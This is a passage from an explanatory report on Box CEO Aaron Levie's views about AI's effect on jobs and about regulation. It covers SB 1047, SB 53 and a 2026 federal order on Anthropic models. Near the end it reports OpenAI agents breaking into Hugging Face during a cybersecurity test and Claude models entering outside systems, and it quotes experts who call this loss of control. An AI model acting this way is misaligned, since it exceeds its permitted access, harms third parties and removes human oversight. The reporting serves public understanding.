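|---|---:|---:|
| January 2022 | 2,172 | +12.3% |
| January 2023 | 2,487 | +14.5% |
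| January 2024 | 2,530 | +1.7% |
| January 2025 | 2,810 | +11.1% |
| January 2026 | 2,912 | +3.6% |

Box has kept growing, as Levie said it would, but it added staff faster in the two years to January 2023 than in any year since. The table can't isolate AI's effect, because interest rates, sales and many other things also affect hiring, but it does rule out the simple account that AI sharply accelerated hiring at Box.

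*Box CEO says AI is driving hiring, not layoffs* (The News International, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Box expected to pass 3,000 employees by the start of 2027. Its headcount would grow by about 3%, while its income had risen 11% in the latest quarter. Box had created 13 new types of job, including AI architects and AI solutions managers, and had not slowed its hiring of engineers. Levie said Box could now afford to enter smaller markets by hiring "one or two to do the work of 10". This adds jobs only if Box would otherwise have hired fewer people for those markets.

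He attributed the growth to Box both selling and using AI. Most companies only use AI, so they will not get the benefit of selling it. Stephan Meier, a business professor at Columbia, doubted that hiring like Box's would make up for AI-related job losses across the economy. He also pointed out, in The Star's *How 1 tech company created 13 new types of jobs* (2026), that office computers had created whole IT departments. But Low (2026) notes that it was unclear whether the new AI roles would be permanent.

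### What has happened to output and jobs

Levie's argument depends on AI producing more useful output and on people buying that output. The study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang gives mixed support. It found that AI raised coding activity far more than software releases, which fits his view that people still have a lot to do after an agent has written something. But downloads did not rise to match the releases, which is worse for his argument because it suggests that the extra software did not attract a matching number of users. However, download figures would probably miss much of the software that companies write for themselves, where he expects a lot of the growth.

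By November 2026, Levie was saying that teams that redesigned their work around AI could produce up to ten times as much, according to IBTimes UK's *Box CEO Aaron Levie Warns AI Could Create 10X Productivity Gap* (2026). If that became normal, all those teams could stay the same size only if customers wanted ten times as much output. Podcast Alpha's *Aaron Levie* reports him saying that, from what he sees across customers, people want more than twice as much software when it gets cheaper. That increase would be enough to maintain team sizes if AI halved the labour needed, but far too little if AI cut it by 90%.

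Technology companies announced nearly 46,000 layoffs in March 2026, the worst month in more than a year, and more executives were naming AI as a factor. TechCrunch's *Does your CEO have AI psychosis?* (2026) reported in late May that the industry's layoffs that year had almost reached the total for all of 2025. ClickUp, which makes project management software, had cut 22% of its staff in favour of AI agents.

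Levie blamed some of these cuts on what he called "AI psychosis". He argued that the executives who decide AI can replace a job often know the least about what it involves. In *Sweeping Silicon Valley layoffs are proof that tech CEOs are suffering*, Angelo (2026) reports Levie's complaint that these executives see only the "happy path", where everything works. He may be right about ClickUp and other companies, and they may have to hire again. But people lose their jobs when an executive believes AI can replace them, whether or not it can.

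Casey Newton, Platformer's founder, noted in May 2026 that job openings for software engineers were at their highest in three years and that Amazon planned to hire about as many engineering interns as in recent years. Neither figure measures employment, but both would be surprising if companies had largely stopped needing programmers.

The evidence on young workers is more worrying for Levie's argument. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a study of American payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work since generative AI became widespread. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The data ended in mid-2025 and could not settle how much of the fall was due to AI, but the pattern is what one would expect if AI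 first replaced the simpler work that companies give to beginners.

### The case against him

On the podcast, Newton asked Levie about the layoffs and whether there would still be as many software engineers in three years. Levie said there would be more. He argued that technology companies had hired too many engineers, while banks, carmakers and drug companies could not compete for good ones. With AI, he said, a project that used to need 30 to 50 engineers might need 5 to 10, so these companies could finally afford it. He had found Eli Lilly advertising for a "lab automation software adviser" and expected hundreds of thousands or even millions of similar jobs.

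By his figures, companies would have to start five or six times as many projects just to employ the same number of engineers. This is possible, since many companies outside technology have poor software and long lists of things to fix. But one job advertisement is not much evidence that it is happening.

Newton also worried that the remaining work would be dull, because people would spend their days checking what AI had written. Levie agreed that some engineers already felt this way, but he thought engineering was unusual because so much of it is writing text that an agent can write instead. In his view, doctors would be glad to stop typing up notes, and bankers would rather meet clients than move pictures around a presentation. He may be right about many of them, but they will enjoy the change only if their employers let them keep the time they save.

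His main reply to fears of replacement was that AI does the first 80% of a professional's work, but nearly all the value is in the remaining 20%. He said people see this in their own jobs but forget it when they look at someone else's. An amateur can get AI to draft a contract or write an app, but somebody still has to check the contract and keep the app running. He argued that customers ask for more as AI takes over more of the work, so experts always have something left to do.

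This argument explains why experienced people may keep their jobs, but it is less helpful in explaining how beginners will gain experience. They often learn to do the last 20% of the work by doing the first 80%. Levie told students that no degree was "off the table", and that computer science graduates should expect to automate clinical trials at a drug company instead of building a simple app. His advice helps only if the drug company will hire graduates with no experience of that work.

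In the longer term, AI may learn to do the last 20% too. In his December 2025 essay, Levie wrote that AI was still nowhere near building and maintaining what people wanted entirely on its own. Yet early that year he had told Labenz that, if progress continued, models might handle basically any task within a few years. A model that could do that could also call the customers, check the contracts and manage the other agents. AllMind AI's *Box CEO Says AI Efficiency Gains Are Fueling Hiring And Business Growth* contrasts him with the investor Vinod Khosla, who expects AI to eliminate most jobs by 2030. If Khosla is right, cheaper work could still lead companies to do vastly more of it, but they would no longer need people to do the additional work.

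## What did he want governments to do about AI, and what did he say about its risks?

Levie wanted governments to put few restraints on AI and to help the industry with talent, chips and open models. He gave his general reason in May 2025, when Bob Safian asked him on Masters of Scale why the head of a software company was attacking President Trump's tariffs. Levie said a punitive tariff adds a cost to a country's products that foreign competitors don't have to pay. He opposed regulation too, calling it "equally an artificial increase in the cost" of doing business. He admitted that his position on regulation conflicted with his usual Democratic views.

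The comparison leaves out the purpose of a safety rule. A steel tariff raises the price of a car without making it safer. Requiring a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities also costs money, but it may prevent harm to people who never bought the product, and the developer may otherwise have little financial reason to prevent that harm. Whether a rule is worth its cost depends on how likely and how bad the harm is, which Levie rarely discusses.

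### The California bill

Levie had already used this kind of reasoning against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties and liability on developers of the largest AI models. On the All-In Podcast that December, after the governor had vetoed the bill, he said that states acting separately would set conflicting rules. He thought the bill treated progress in AI as inherently risky, and he feared that liability might deter Meta from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify.

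The bill's final text was fairly narrow. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These were harms such as mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes a model committed with little human oversight also counted if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

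The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation hurt someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, that would be up to $10 million and then up to $30 million, in addition to any damages.

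Levie had a point about progress, because the bill covered models based on their size and cost, so developers took on duties before anyone had shown that their models were dangerous. But the duties concerned only extreme harms, and a developer could still release a model if it found no unreasonable risk that the model would cause them.

His worry about Meta was also partly justified. Meta's largest open model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, had used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under half the threshold, so the bill would have affected its successors. The duty to shut a model down applied only to copies the developer controlled. Still, people who download an open model can often strip out its safeguards cheaply, and Meta would have had to take reasonable care against the disasters that might follow, which could well have made it hesitate to release open models. But Meta became more cautious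 without the bill. In July 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, called it "a light touch, basic safety bill", Fortune (2024) reported in July. The bill then still required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, a penalty the legislature later removed. Supporters also pointed out that people can already sue a company whose carelessness injures them. In their view, the bill mostly spelled out what care meant for the largest models, and much of the liability Levie feared already existed.

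Governor Gavin Newsom's reasons for the veto were quite different from Levie's. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also wrote that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and might need to act alone if Congress did nothing. Wiener replied that the veto left developers of "an extremely powerful technology" with no binding restrictions from American policymakers, according to Fortune (2024).

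A year later, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It protects employees who raise concerns, but it doesn't require a yearly outside audit, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. In a statement released by the California State Senate, Jessica Newman, who studies AI risk at Berkeley, said the law would produce public information that helps reveal threats in time. Levie's objection to liability is much weaker against a law like this.

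His prediction about conflicting rules has proved somewhat more accurate. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, borrowed heavily from SB 53 but set a different deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours. Developers can satisfy both laws' deadlines by meeting the shorter one, so this conflict is more a nuisance than a barrier. It would become more serious if many states passed laws that developers could not all obey at once.

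### From Harris to Musk

Levie was milder about President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order required developers of models above the same computing threshold to tell the federal government about their training and safety tests. It created no new liability, so by Levie's own standard it burdened developers relatively little. On All-In, Levie also supported Trump's choice of the investor David Sacks as White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks was one of the show's regular hosts, so Levie was unlikely to criticise him there.

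Levie had backed Kamala Harris for president. In July 2024, he wanted her to publish "a tech policy framework" by the end of the week (Fortune, 2024). Fortune paraphrased him as saying that more donors would support her if she showed she was friendly to the industry.

The week after Harris lost, he told POLITICO that Democrats should support Elon Musk's new job cutting government spending and regulation. He said he had already argued for cutting wasteful regulation "on the Harris side". Most of his examples weren't about AI models. He said that San Francisco's zoning rules held back housing, that data centres struggled to get enough energy, and that his friends in climate technology could not get projects built in Democratic states. He also mentioned a review of how rocket launches might affect whales or sharks, though he said he didn't know the details.

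Levie thought overregulating AI could stop the regular breakthroughs people had come to expect. When POLITICO's interviewer asked about harm to the environment and to minorities, he said he worried about overdoing deregulation and that severe effects on any group needed careful thought. He didn't say how the government should decide when deregulation had gone too far. He was "going on faith" that Musk would approach red tape as he had approached rockets and electric cars.

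Musk was the person Levie trusted most to remove regulation, but the two disagreed about SB 1047, the most prominent AI bill of the year. Musk had supported it, calling it a "tough call" but arguing that the state should regulate AI like any other technology that poses a risk to the public.

By May 2025, Levie was giving the Trump administration "decently high marks" on AI. He told Masters of Scale that some of Musk's cost-cutting made sense, but that tariffs were an economic disaster. Box sells to federal agencies and was offering them discounts by that September, so it had a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the administration. His remarks on tariffs suggest that this did not stop him from criticizing it.

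### What he wanted from Washington

In the same interview, Levie gave Safian a wish list for AI policy and rated the administration's progress on it. He approved of its support for open-source AI, because he thought systems improved faster when more people could test them. He also approved of its reluctance to regulate. He wanted the United States to make far more of its own chips, but gave progress there only a "sort of check" because tariffs were working against it.

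Levie gave immigration his worst mark, "neutral to negative", though he added that Biden had done no better. He wanted the government to give a green card (permanent residence) to anyone who graduated from an American college in AI or computer science. He argued that by keeping these graduates out, the country would lose far more jobs over ten years than they might take in the short run, because they would build companies wherever they lived, and those companies would attract more engineers, buy more computing power and create more jobs nearby. He named Sergey Brin of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, both immigrants, as the kind of founder he wanted to keep.

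We can't tell from two very successful founders how many jobs an average graduate would create, but his broader claim that graduates would create jobs is plausible. Policy then moved further from what he wanted in September 2025, when Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners.

Levie was calmer about China than many people in American AI policy. He told Safian that he was "weirdly less afraid of China", although he considered its hacking and theft of intellectual property huge problems. He wanted the United States to lead because more of the profits would go to the country that did, but he did not believe that everything was over if China won. He treated the race as a commercial one. People who are more afraid usually worry about weapons, surveillance and espionage, and of those he addressed only the hacking.

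### Hallucination, leaks and the OpenAI board

The AI risks Levie discussed were usually risks to companies using it. One was hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact. He told Masters of Scale that the danger was greatest when a model answered in about three seconds, too quickly to look for current sources. He expected deep research tools to do better.

Another risk was the leaking of confidential files, which he had raised in 2023 with his story about companies that forgot to check permissions. Agents make this problem larger because each one is in effect a new user of the company's data and can open files far faster than a person. In May 2026, he told Platformer that cybersecurity had been one of the main subjects in AI for the past few weeks. He meant leaked customer data, stolen credentials and infected software packages, and said he did not mean "the Mythos part",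 a reference to an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Podcast Alpha lists an April 2026 episode in which he discussed agents as a company's biggest security threat. Box sells controls over who can open which file, so its customers pay it to reduce these risks.

He hardly discussed catastrophic misuse, such as someone using a model to make a biological weapon, or loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Neither comes up in the Masters of Scale interview, where he called himself "a 99 percentile optimist". His conversation at a live event in May 2024 did cover "the evolving AI safety debate", according to Big Technology's *What Cheaper, Faster, and Smarter AI Gets Us*. But he mostly spoke as someone deciding what to build and sell next. Semafor, which interviewed him jointly with Eric Yuan of Zoom, noted that Levie took a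 pragmatic view of existing AI, while Yuan openly said he had no idea whether today's business world would survive much more capable systems.

Levie was similarly practical about the crisis at OpenAI. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. The board ran a non-profit that controlled the commercial company, and it owed its duty to OpenAI's mission of developing AI for everyone's benefit, not to investors. Levie's lesson that December was "Don't have weird corporate structures", according to Fortune's *Box CEO Aaron Levie's top takeaway from OpenAI meltdown* (2023).

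It is sensible advice for most start-ups, whose investors and employees want to know who is in charge. But OpenAI had deliberately chosen its structure so that somebody could overrule its commercial interests if safety required it. The crisis showed that this check was weak, since the board could not enforce its decision. A conventional structure would remove the check. Levie wanted both conventional companies and light regulation, but he did not explain what else would restrain a developer that was taking too much risk.

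### Was it too early to regulate?

In June 2026, the federal government intervened much more abruptly than SB 1047 would have. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To comply, Anthropic turned both models off for every customer, as Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (2026) recounts.

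In a post that Marginal Revolution's *Aaron Levie on current implicit AI regulation* (2026) reprinted, Levie wrote that the United States now had "de facto AI regulation". He expected the government to review powerful models before release. He called this inevitable as models improved, but added, "I think it's too early". He predicted that releases would pile up and arrive in larger, less frequent steps. At best, AI would still reach the same point, but at worst, developers would lack the small steps they needed to make the next ones. He also expected other countries to build their own AI, probably on open models, to avoid depending on American permission.

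A few days after the order, he told an audience in San Francisco that it might be the closest thing yet to the "AI pause" critics wanted and could give China a long-term economic advantage, according to Big Technology (2026). In another post that summer, he argued that models as good at hacking as Mythos would soon be open to anyone. He said holding back American models would then leave the country "neither more secure nor better off strategically", as Webull's *Aaron Levie Says 'It Should Be 100% Obvious'* reports. China's progress had not frightened him a year earlier, but its ability to catch up was now his main reason for opposing restrictions.

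The argument about security leaves out the value of a delay. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, even a few months' head start lets defenders repair some of them before attackers have a similar model. Levie has a stronger case against this order, which took the models away from defenders too. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said at the same San Francisco event that the order made no technical sense.

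His view that regulation was premature was tested more directly in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude models had entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error gave them internet access, according to Webull.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety-testing company Apollo Research, said the Hugging Face attack should make people take loss of control seriously. He told Fortune (2026) that nobody had intended it, no human was directing it and it did real harm. Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, said the attack had been a matter of time and exposed a huge blind spot in AI policy (Toner, *Helen Toner*, 2026).

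The case for acting earlier rests largely on timing. Laws take time to pass and take effect: SB 53 came into force 15 months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Levie had said in early 2025 that some form of AGI might arrive within a few years. If he was right, a government that waited for clear proof of danger could easily have its rules ready too late. He expected companies to adopt AI slowly, but slow adoption would not have prevented these break-ins, which began inside the developers' own tests, before any customer was involved.

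For the same reason, reviewing models before release would not have been enough. Lawfare points out that OpenAI had delayed the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request, yet that model was one of the two involved in the Hugging Face attack. Lawfare says regulation is certain to come, but it warns against taking "we need regulation" as the whole lesson, because it does not think the models' actions were the most revealing part of the incident. It also cites its editor Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that export controls already work as an off switch for the most advanced models but have serious due-process problems.

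The details of a law matter more than whether there is one. SB 1047 would have imposed some duties before training began and required a report within 72 hours if a model's unrequested actions clearly raised the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that hurts nobody may fall outside that part of the law. Neither would necessarily have prevented the attacks. But requiring prompt reports of such incidents would be a small burden on developers, and it would give legislators the evidence that Levie implied they lacked when he said "too early".

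Levie does not seem to have commented publicly on the break-ins. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, argued that the break-ins should make every company rethink how it secures its agents. That concern is much closer to the risks Levie does talk about. Levie had also begun to take the public's hostility to AI seriously. Lonsdale, in *Box CEO Aaron Levie on Silicon Valley's AI Problem*, describes a conversation with him in mid-2026 about an AI crisis that the industry had brought on itself, and why it might become the main issue of the next presidential election.
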